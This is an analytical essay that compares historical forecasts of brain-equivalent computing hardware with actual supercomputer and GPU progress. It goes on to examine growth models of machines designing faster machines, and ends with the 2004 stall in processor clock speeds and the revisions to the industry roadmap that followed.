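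For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. The date at which he expected computers to match this varied with the publication:

- His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gives 2019 for a machine costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, in a passage quoted by Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post.
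- The 2001 essay gives 2010 for supercomputers. For $1,000 it gives 2023 in one place and about 2020 in another.
- The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), keeps 2023 but lowers the requirement to 10^16, which he considered enough to reproduce what each brain region does.
- A later article, Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), returns to 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by around 2020.

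The appendix also estimates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19 calculations per second. On Kurzweil's curve, this thousandfold increase delays the date by only about eight years, to 2031 or 2032. The curve is so steep that almost any estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date within a few decades.

### How the hardware dates turned out

The supercomputer forecasts are the easiest to check. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, so Moravec's 1988 forecast came true several years early and at a lower price. According to another of Bostrom's postscripts, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005. This was well within his range for the lower estimate, but only about a quarter of the speed IBM had planned for that year.

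Later records come from the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second they perform on a standard linear algebra problem. The first machine on the list to pass 10^17 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which reached 1.22 × 10^17 in June 2018, between Bostrom's dates of 2015 and 2024. The record had doubled about every 15 months since December 1997, almost exactly midway between the two doubling times he assumed. Kurzweil was slightly too optimistic about supercomputers. The leader in November 2010 reached 2.6 × 10^15, and the first machine above 2 × 10^16 appeared in June 2013.

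Bostrom got the date right even though the trend he named did not last. The speed of individual processors grew far more slowly after the mid-2000s, and supercomputers kept improving mainly because builders put more processors into them. Summit contains more than 27,000 graphics processors, chips designed to do many similar calculations at once. Bostrom had allowed for this, since he thought the work of simulating a brain should be easy to divide among many processors, in which case only throughput matters.

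Moravec's forecast for cheap machines is harder to score because he gave it in MIPS, and manufacturers now rate chips in FLOP per second. Grace converted the figure with a formula that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had derived in 2008 from the record of past computers, in which MFLOPS are millions of FLOP per second:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

At about 0.3 FLOP per instruction, 100 million MIPS equals about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Counting each instruction as one FLOP would make the target about 3.3 times as high, which is less than two doublings.

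In 2015 Grace put the price of hardware at about $3 for each billion FLOP per second. At that price, the hardware Moravec thought would match a human brain would have cost $90,000. She estimated that prices were falling tenfold every four years, which would bring it down to $1,000 in about 2023. The GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card for computer games that Nvidia rates at 2.98 × 10^13 FLOP per second, went on sale in September 2020 for $699. A complete computer built around one cost perhaps $1,500, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec's hardware therefore arrived in the 2020s, as he had predicted in 1998 and earlier than he expected in 2008. If it had depended on general-purpose processors that improved at the rate of the two Apple laptops, it would have arrived in about 2030.

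The RTX 3080's speed rating is a theoretical peak, though, and the card meets Moravec's specification only for speed, not for memory. He specified 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has 10,000. Moravec and Bostrom had both assumed that computers would have about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The RTX 3080 has one byte for every 3,000 operations per second, so Bostrom's argument that speed, not memory, would be the bottleneck looks much weaker for cheap machines.

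Kurzweil's price-performance dates were less accurate. Future and Cosmos compared his 2019 forecast with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about 1/1,800 of the speed he had forecast. This comparison overstates the error, because graphics cards provided computing power much more cheaply. The $4,000 in Kurzweil's forecast was worth about $6,000 by 2019, and a year later that would have bought eight RTX 3080 cards with a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, still less than 1/80 of the forecast speed.

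Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 in 2005 dollars, equivalent to nearly $1,600 in 2023, would buy 10^16 calculations per second by that year. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale at $1,599 in late 2022, has a peak of about 8.3 × 10^13, or 1/120 of that. However, Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay that his figures from 2000 onwards were based on special neural-network calculations at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Allowing the whole factor of 100 could make the forecast nearly correct, but he expected the saving to come especially from partly analog circuits, which consumer computers do not use. Graphics cards have recovered part of the factor by adding circuits for fast, low-precision neural-network arithmetic.

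| Forecast | Hardware | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions (about 3 × 10^13 FLOP) for $1,000 | 2020s | 2020, at peak rating; far too little memory |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 in a supercomputer | 2015 or 2024 | 2018 |
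| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 | 2019 | Over 80 times too slow in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer | 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | 2023 | About 120 times too slow in ordinary arithmetic |

All speeds in the table are per second. Moravec expected cheap human-level hardware in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected it between 2019 and 2023. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed was at least 100 times higher, but his date was no later because he also assumed faster growth.

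### From hardware to intelligence

None of the three thought a fast enough computer would be intelligent without suitable software, but they disagreed with many AI researchers about how much of the difficulty was hardware. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec replied that from 1960 to 1990 individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as computers improved. When their computing power began to rise after 1990, programs started to read text, recognize speech and steer cars. Chess programs, whose sponsors had paid for large computers all along, had improved steadily. This history is reasonable evidence that a lack of hardware had held AI back, but weaker evidence that nothing else was missing. Moravec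 himself credited the progress in chess to "a handful of good ideas" as well as to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

In his 2008 article, Moravec says it would count against his view if engineers could not reproduce some animal or human skill even after robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain. The article also contains a smaller, earlier test. He expected that by 2010 robots the size of people, with lizard-like minds running at 20,000 MIPS, would be able to dust, vacuum and take out the garbage. A few high-end desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS when he wrote this, but nobody was selling such a robot in 2010, so at that level, at least, having sufficient hardware did not produce the ability.

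Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the whole brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour to rent at 2015 prices, and that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. If the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Since it had not, either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought or software was a serious obstacle, and the price data are not enough to determine which. Simulating a brain at the levels of detail Sandberg and Bostrom considered most plausible would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second, which Grace priced at $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour.

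Bostrom and Kurzweil both expected neuroscience to supply the software. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that within about 15 years, by 2012, researchers would know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial structure to copy them. In 2005 he noted that AI had apparently seen no major breakthrough, although supercomputers had passed his lower estimate. In 2008 he clarified that he had only been outlining the case for superhuman AI by 2033, which he considered less than 50 percent likely.

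Kurzweil called human-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software by 2029, because brain scanning was improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never converted this improvement into years or compared it with the hardware trend. Even if scanning resolution doubled every year, we would still need to know how many doublings a working theory of the brain requires.

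AI Impacts also reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the "singularity", a period of technological change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. He projected that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10^26 calculations per second, equal to all living human brains combined. But he placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when each year's production would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts found no clear reason why the singularity should require a billion times human capacity rather than an equal amount.

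Whatever one believes about software, the method also leaves out the computation needed to produce a mind, counting only what is needed to run a finished one. If a brain performs 10^14 operations per second and takes 20 years to grow up, it performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in that time. A computer that just matches the brain's speed would also need 20 years to do them, and a developer who wanted the result in three months would need a machine 80 times as fast. This assumes that the developer already has a design that learns as well as a child. Finding one could take many failed attempts, each requiring its own training run.

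Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, expected manufacturers to train robots' software on factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into each robot. He considered this an advantage robots had over animals, which have to learn individually. But his date for human-level hardware was still the year the robot's own computer would become affordable. The factory supercomputer would have needed 10^17 operations per second, which no machine on the TOP500 list reached until 2018.

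Because human-level AI would also have to be trained, the price of a personal computer was a poor guide to when anyone could develop it. Including training does not necessarily make every date later, since developers can afford far more than $1,000 for a system that they will copy many times, and better algorithms might need less computation than the brain uses. Later forecasters instead estimated the total computation needed for training.

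## The argument that faster computers would design still faster ones

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil extended a hardware trend until it reached the brain's estimated capacity. That trend came from people designing each generation of computers at the speed of human thought. Several writers asked what would happen to the trend if machines took over the design work and ran on the hardware they designed. Each improvement would make the designers faster, so the next one would arrive sooner. In the simplest version of the argument, computers become infinitely fast within three years.

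In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the process of faster computers designing still faster ones a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. A machine that runs twice as fast has the same thoughts in half the time, which Chalmers does not count as an increase in intelligence. Either explosion could happen without the other, and their hardware requirements differ.

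### Good's large machine and Solomonoff's cheap ones

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers adds that if people designed the first such machine, then it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

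Good's argument does not depend on any trend in hardware. He thought computers were likely to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does, but he expected an ultraintelligent machine to need an "ultraparallel" design. His abstract predicted that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". A few years earlier, Good (1962) suggested that a machine might improve itself by becoming larger, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. By the time of the longer paper, according to Chalmers, he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

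Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked on mathematical theories of learning, added growth rates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while the number of computer scientists stays constant, and that twice as many computer scientists would make it halve in two. Once a machine can do a computer scientist's work, anyone with money can enlarge the research community by buying computers. He described this with two equations:

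dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here *c* is the size of the research community, counting the human one as 1, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, which starts at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, which makes prices halve every four years when *c* is 1. Combining the two equations gives:

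dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

A larger community makes computing cheaper, and when computing is cheaper the same money buys a larger community, so growth depends on the square of *c*. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. An exact solution makes each time about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the spending to a hundredth, from an *R* of 1 to 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long.

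He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. Matching the computer science community would take ten thousand times as much hardware, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 corresponds to an *R* of 0.1, which puts the infinity in 2036. His 2025 price looks cautious if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, since a $699 graphics card reached that speed in 2020.

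Solomonoff thought an infinity in an equation usually means that the equation has stopped applying. He claimed only that the research community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But nearly all of that growth comes at the very end:

| Size of research community | Time left before the infinity | Time for computing prices to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years | 4 years |
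| 2 | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 14 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |

Reaching 100 would require manufacturers to halve the price of computing every two weeks. So Solomonoff's more modest claim depends on almost all the assumptions that make the infinity implausible. He acknowledged that his critical assumption was that prices would keep falling. Earlier price falls had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

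Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but Solomonoff's equations are based on the number of researchers and on price-performance, and do not require any machine to think faster than a person. They assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which is doubtful because it does not fit the chip industry's history of rising research effort. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff wrote that one large machine would be far more productive than the same capacity divided among separate scientists, because its parts could share ideas completely and almost at once.

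### The 36-month and 26-month versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his version on faster researchers rather than more researchers. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes, assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Once machines as capable as people do the work, each doubling also speeds up the researchers, so the next takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, with the total approaching four years.

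Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the same argument with the popular figure of 18 months. Researchers who run at human speed need 18 months to double the speed of computers. They move onto the new computers and do the next 18 months' work in 9 months, then the next in 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Each term is half the one before, so the terms after the first add up to as much as the first, and the sum is finite. The first ten doublings make the computers about 1,000 times as fast and finish about a day before the 36 months are up.

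In that version, the researchers get faster only when a doubling is complete. Suppose instead that they benefit from every small improvement immediately. Let *s* be their speed relative to a person's, and *T* the time, as they experience it, in which they double the speed of computers. In a short calendar period dt they do s × dt of work, so:

d(ln s)/dt = (ln 2 / T) × s

Without the *s* on the right, this would be ordinary exponential growth. With it, and with *s* equal to 1 at the start, the solution is:

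s = 1 / (1 − t × ln 2 / T)

Speed becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at *t* = *T* / ln 2. For *T* = 18 months, this is about 26 months.

The two totals differ because the researchers in the stepped version work at human speed for the first 18 months, while those in the continuous version are already working faster after a week. The first doubling in the continuous version takes 13 months instead of 18, and every later one is shorter in the same proportion. If the researchers upgraded halfway through each doubling, to computers 1.41 times as fast, the total would be about 31 months. The stepped version is somewhat more realistic because chips arrive in generations.

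A few years after Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec (1999) used the same equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity"). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed and memory of computers by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially. If computers add it in proportion to their own speed, computing power becomes infinite in a finite time. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working while the computers gradually overtake them. Computing power then becomes infinite exactly one doubling time, such as 18 months, after the computers' contribution equals the people's.

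He expected knowledge to multiply computing power because inventions can build on each other. A better sorting method, a simpler processor design and a denser type of circuit might each double performance, and together they would increase it eightfold. But he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened the assumption, he found the infinity surprisingly hard to remove. Growth was only exponential if computing power was proportional to knowledge, but the infinity remained if computing power was proportional to the square of knowledge.

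Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the question to one exponent. If a quantity *x* grows at a rate of x^p, it grows exponentially when *p* is 1 and becomes infinite in a finite time when *p* is even slightly larger. If *p* is 1.1, *x* becomes infinite after 10 units of time, while exponential growth would have multiplied it 22,000-fold by then. The early parts of the two curves are hard to tell apart.

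In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Hal Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and ever more computers and people would be difficult to coordinate. The person who replied to him thought the more serious problem was that models of such growth in effect tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

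The people who made this argument mostly did not believe that computing speed would become infinite. *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes that part of his essay as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing justified assuming an endless 18-month doubling time or machines with exactly human abilities, and that the scenario left out increases in intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed but thinks the brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so there could still be a large and rapid increase. Yudkowsky estimates the room for improvement at a factor of a million or more. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

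### Why Kurzweil's curve did not bend

Kurzweil's published charts assumed no such increase. In about 2001, by his own account, Yudkowsky met Kurzweil and asked him about a graph on which $1,000 computers matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the trend would carry on unchanged when minds with a billion times as much computing power were available to work on it. (Both men called the trend Moore's Law, but they meant computing power, not the number of transistors.)

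Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines would keep the trend going. The machines might become better at improving chips only as fast as chips became harder to improve. Yudkowsky cautions that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

There is a good case for treating the measured trend as the more basic fact, since nobody has observed a superhuman chip designer. By Kurzweil's estimate, the trend had already lasted about a century and continued through four changes of technology. During that time engineers had gained better tools, better theories and many more colleagues, but any added difficulty had offset most of the benefit. Nobody has measured difficulty or knowledge independently, so a modeller can produce almost any forecast by choosing suitable curves for them.

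The model in Kurzweil's 2001 essay also supports his answer. If spending is constant, the model is the same as Moravec's borderline case, in which computers design computers but growth is still only exponential. In these models, the disagreement is about whether a new piece of knowledge adds to computing power or multiplies it.

Yudkowsky answers that the 18 months is how long a particular group of engineers took to double computing speed, and cannot be a basic fact about nature. Those engineers have always thought at the same speed, so the historical record fits two rules equally well. Computing speed may double every 18 calendar months, or after every 18 months of engineers' work. The rules give different predictions only when the engineers speed up. He asks the reader to imagine engineers who think a million times as fast as people and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Under the calendar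 rule, they would need one and a half million years of their own time to produce the next generation of chips, which is very hard to believe. For the curve to continue unchanged, chips would have to become much harder to improve just when machines began designing them.

Yudkowsky connects the two positions to ideas from psychology and economics. The outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, means forecasting a project from the results of similar projects and ignoring the details of the project itself. For example, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips in detail. Someone taking the outside view of computers would extend the measured curve.

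The Lucas critique is a warning against assuming that a measured curve will hold under new conditions. For years, lower unemployment in the United States had come with higher inflation, and policymakers tried to get more jobs by accepting more inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that this relationship had held while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. To predict what will happen under new conditions, a forecaster therefore needs a model of the behaviour that produced the curve. In Yudkowsky's use of the idea, the curve is the growth in computing speed, the behaviour is engineering by people, and the new condition is that the engineers are programs running on the chips.

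The outside view does not clearly favour Kurzweil, because its users disagree about which past cases are similar. The economist Robin Hanson, its main defender in this debate, compared the arrival of thinking machines with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each sharply increased the rate of growth, and he expected another such increase, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. Another participant compared the prediction with earlier beliefs in a coming new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky thinks the method works for Christmas shopping, because one Christmas is much like the next, but works poorly when a new case differs more from the past cases than they differ from each other.

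Yudkowsky seems right that Moore's Law could not keep to the same calendar schedule if engineers thought a million times faster, but that does not establish how much faster chips would improve. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and his claim is only about the direction of the change. His million-fold example also covers only thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world, and developing a chip involves a good deal of such waiting.

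### Faster computers in the design office

Chip designers already use faster computers with each generation. A common objection to Yudkowsky is that the historical trend therefore already includes the feedback he describes, and that there is no reason to expect growth to exceed that trend.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines Intel's engineers either restricted to computers from 1998 or given sealed computers from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that computing speed would double every 19 months in the first case and every 17 in the second, instead of every 18, because the computers on the engineers' desks were not what limited their progress. On this view, faster computers had helped engineers design still faster ones, but only slightly. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips, however, hardware six doublings ahead would make everything they did 64 times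 as fast.

Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, disagreed in the comments. The speed of a chip depends on its slowest signal paths, and engineers find these by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins, and computing power usually limited the quality of the simulations. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip. Developing it takes many physical experiments, and much of that work would not go faster, so he cautiously assumed no gain there.

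Harris, who was giving rough estimates from experience, remarked that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. This matters for the equations because, if it continued, faster computers would speed up only the engineers' own thinking. The time spent on simulation would not shrink, since each new chip would need correspondingly more of it.

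### What a fixed delay does

Both the 36-month and the 26-month totals depend on the demanding assumption that every part of the work speeds up as much as the researchers do. In Chalmers's own illustration, every two years of the machines' own time produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After 24 generations the machines are about ten times as intelligent as at the start, but the 24th generation has to design and manufacture its successor in less than eight seconds.

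Suppose instead that 6 of the 18 months go on fabrication and experiments that nobody can speed up, and the other 12 on thinking. Each doubling of speed halves the thinking time, while the 6 months stay the same. The doublings take:

18, 12, 9, 7.5, 6.75, … months

The doubling times approach 6 months but never get shorter. Ten doublings take 10 × 6 months of waiting plus just under 24 months of thinking, or about 84 months in all, compared with 180 at the original rate. Growth ends up about three times as fast, but it is exponential, so computing speed never becomes infinite.

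| Part of each doubling that cannot speed up | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time approached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 0 |
| 1 month | 44 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 84 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 132 months | 12 months |
| All 18 months | 180 months | 18 months |

Any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity, but growth is still very fast if the delay is short. With a delay of one month, computers become 1,000 times as fast in under four years instead of fifteen. In practice, the rate of growth therefore depends on how much of the work is waiting, which nobody in this debate measured.

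Yudkowsky anticipated part of the problem by assuming in his 2008 scenario that robots improve at the same rate as computers, so the researchers also have faster hands and eyes. Faster robots would save time moving silicon wafers between machines, but chemical reactions limit the speed of some steps, and a factory still has to be built. The delay could also lengthen as transistors become harder to make. But very fast researchers could think much harder about each experiment and might need fewer of them. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought the question mattered much, because he expected a self-improving machine to rewrite its software or rent more computers before waiting for new chips.

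### Whether exponential growth is an explosion

If the delay is fixed, growth is exponential, but Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that exponential growth need not be an explosion. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, he pointed out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year and become roughly ten billion times greater, yet its effect on society had been gradual. People value computing for what they can do with it, and he thought each doubling tended to add less than the one before.

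Felten's comparison with the past is reassuring only if the new growth rate is close to the old one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a ten-billion-fold increase takes about 50 years. With the six-month delay, it would take less than 19, and the world would have much less time to adjust.

Felten's second objection concerns intelligence instead of speed. Computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a machine with far more intelligence would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten worked out the case in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and found that it rises barely faster than a straight line. He thought it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know, and he placed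 the burden of proof on those who expected an explosion.

The conclusion drawn from chess depends partly on the scale used to measure skill. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64 percent at any level of play, so each further 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in odds, and it is unclear which corresponds to skill at designing machines. Yudkowsky's evidence supports the opposite conclusion but is no more direct. He argues that humans, with about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, have far more than four times the practical ability, and that evolution did not need longer and longer periods to produce each improvement. In a later paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers wrote that the key issue is whether a given increase in a machine's intelligence leads to an equal increase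 in the intelligence of the machines it can design. If the first increase were 10 percent and each later one were half the size of the one before, the endless series would raise intelligence by little more than 20 percent.

A speed explosion could happen even if intelligence had diminishing returns of this kind, because machines would only have to think the same thoughts faster. That requires hardware on which a single mind can run faster. Chalmers began from the "familiar observation" that processing speed doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario instead allowed for growth that came mainly from adding processors. He assumed that a simulated brain, being highly parallel, could run faster on more processors, up to the number it could use. In 2013 he wrote that the trend in serial speed had broken down in 2004, six years before Chalmers's paper.

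## Clock speeds stall and the roadmap is revised, 2004 to 2013

In November 2004 Intel began selling a Pentium 4 processor that ran at 3.8 GHz. A month earlier it had cancelled a planned 4 GHz version, and it did not sell a desktop processor with a standard clock of 4 GHz until 2014.

Before 2004, the ITRS forecasts showed no obvious mismatch with the market. The table lists the near-term figures from the 2001 edition, as Kahng reproduced them, beside the fastest desktop processor Intel sold each year.

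| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop processor (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.68 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.32 | 3.06 |
| 2003 | 3.09 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 3.99 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 5.17 | 3.8 |
| 2006 | 5.63 | 3.8 |

For three years Intel was ahead of the roadmap. By 2006 it was a third below it, and the gap was growing every year.

### Why the voltage could not keep falling

Under Dennard scaling, a chip gives off no more heat when its transistors shrink, because its voltage falls along with their dimensions. The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak a small current when they are off.

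A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate rises above a threshold. Below the threshold the current does not stop completely, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get across anyway. Lowering the threshold by about 90 millivolts (mV) lets roughly ten times as many across:

leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / 90 mV)

The 90 millivolts is typical of real chips. The minimum for a conventional transistor at room temperature is about 60 millivolts. This limit depends on temperature, not the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it.

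If a transistor has a supply voltage of 1.2 volts and a threshold voltage of 0.3 volts, shrinking it by Dennard's rule multiplies both by 0.7, to 0.84 and 0.21 volts. The 90-millivolt drop in threshold makes each transistor leak about ten times as much, and the shrink also fits twice as many transistors on the chip.

If designers instead left the threshold at 0.3 volts, the transistor would gain less speed from the shrink. The current through a switched-on transistor depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, and that margin would fall from 0.9 to 0.54 volts, which is 0.6 of its old value instead of 0.7. After two or three more shrinks, the transistor would hardly switch on.

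Engineers could let leakage multiply while it was a tiny part of a chip's power, but by the 2000s it was a daily concern for processor designers. In slides for circuit designers, Naffziger (2006) noted that a chip's slowest transistors set its top clock frequency, while its smallest ones set its leakage. Among chips whose top frequencies differed by a factor of 1.25, leakage differed by more than a factor of three.

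Supply voltages settled at around one volt. Since switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, a 0.7 shrink changes the heat from each square millimetre by these factors:

- if the voltage falls too: 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 / 0.49 = about 1
- if the voltage stays the same: 0.7 × 1.4 / 0.49 = 2
- if the voltage and the clock both stay the same: 0.7 / 0.49 = about 1.4

At a fixed voltage, a chip packed with smaller transistors gives off about 40 percent more heat per unit of area even if its clock gets no faster. Cooling that could remove the extra heat would have cost more than customers would pay. According to the 2011 edition of the ITRS, processor power levelled off at about 120 watts because packages and cooling were expensive and heat made chips less reliable.

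### More cores instead of a faster one

Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processor cores on each chip. The roadmap's design group had recommended this in 2001, because two slower cores at half the voltage can do the same work as one faster core while using a quarter of the power.

All of that saving comes from the lower voltage. If the voltage cannot fall, two cores at half the frequency use as much switching power as one core at full frequency. The leakage that stopped clock speeds from rising therefore also limited how many cores a chip could run at once.

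The design group also lowered its forecast for the number of cores. In 2005 it expected the number to double with every technology generation. In 2007 it changed this to a doubling every other generation and assumed that designers would use the remaining transistors to make cores larger. By 2011 its model started with four cores in 2007 and doubled the number every four years, because power was limited and programmers had trouble dividing work among many cores. That gives about 19 cores in 2016. Intel's Xeon E5-2699 v4, a large server processor from that year, had 22.

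Extra cores do not raise serial speed. Most programs mix steps that must follow one another with steps that can run side by side, and a formula known as Amdahl's law gives the gain. If *s* is the share of the work that must run in sequence and *n* is the number of cores:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of a program's work is sequential, the program runs 3.1 times as fast on 4 cores as on one, 6.4 times as fast on 16, and never more than 10 times as fast, however many cores it uses.

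Serial speed kept rising after 2004, but far more slowly than in the 1990s. Designers still found ways to complete more instructions per clock cycle, so a 4 GHz core of 2014 was a good deal faster than a 3.8 GHz core of 2004. Ten more years at the 1990s pace would have made cores at least 50 times faster.

### The revisions of 2003, 2007 and 2011

The design group raised its clock speed forecast shortly before the stall and did not lower it immediately afterwards. In 2001 it had assumed that the clock cycle would stop shrinking at 16 FO4 delays, the standard measure of gate delay. It lowered this floor to 12 in the 2003 edition. In the 2005 edition of the ITRS it kept the floor at 12, on the grounds that advances in circuits and processor design made 10 to 12 achievable. With the same transistors, a 12-delay cycle makes the clock a third faster than a 16-delay cycle, so the transistor delays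 in the 2001 edition would give about 38 GHz in 2016 instead of 28.8 GHz. Once the cycle reached 12 delays, clock speed would still rise at the same rate as transistor speed, about 17 percent a year.

The 2005 chapter on processors also warned that packages could not keep supporting such high voltages and frequencies. By 2020, processors built by existing methods would use nearly four times the power their packages allowed.

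The chapter also describes how the forecast had become partly circular. The engineers who wrote the transistor tables had treated past growth in clock frequency as a requirement for future transistors. To meet it, they specified transistors with high leakage and extremely thin insulation. The design group then projected clock frequency by assuming that these transistors would arrive.

The large cut came in 2007, when the ITRS design group lowered both the starting point and the growth rate of the clock frequency forecast. According to the ITRS's *Design* (2007), the group was responsible for the models of clock frequency, density and power. The group put the 2007 clock at 4.7 GHz, the same speed as IBM's POWER6, a server processor that went on sale that year. A 12-delay cycle with the transistors that the 2001 edition required for 2007 would have given about 9 GHz.

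For later years, the 2007 edition of the ITRS has a growth rate of "about 8%" in place of the 17.2 percent used in 2005. Its table rises to 9.18 GHz in 2016 and 14.3 GHz in 2022:

(14.343 / 4.700)^(1/15) = 1.077, or 7.7 percent a year

This is the same as a factor of 1.25 for each three-year generation, which is how the design group expressed it elsewhere. (Compounding the rounded 8 percent gives 9.4 GHz for 2016, slightly more than the table.)

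The transistor engineers kept their own target of 17 percent a year. In theory, future chips could therefore have run faster than the clock table showed, but designers were supposed to use the slack to save power. The clock figures had been the highest frequencies that the transistors and the length of the clock cycle allowed, but from 2007 they were the highest that a power budget allowed. The assumed budget was 200 watts per chip in a note to the 2007 table but about 120 in the chapter on processors.

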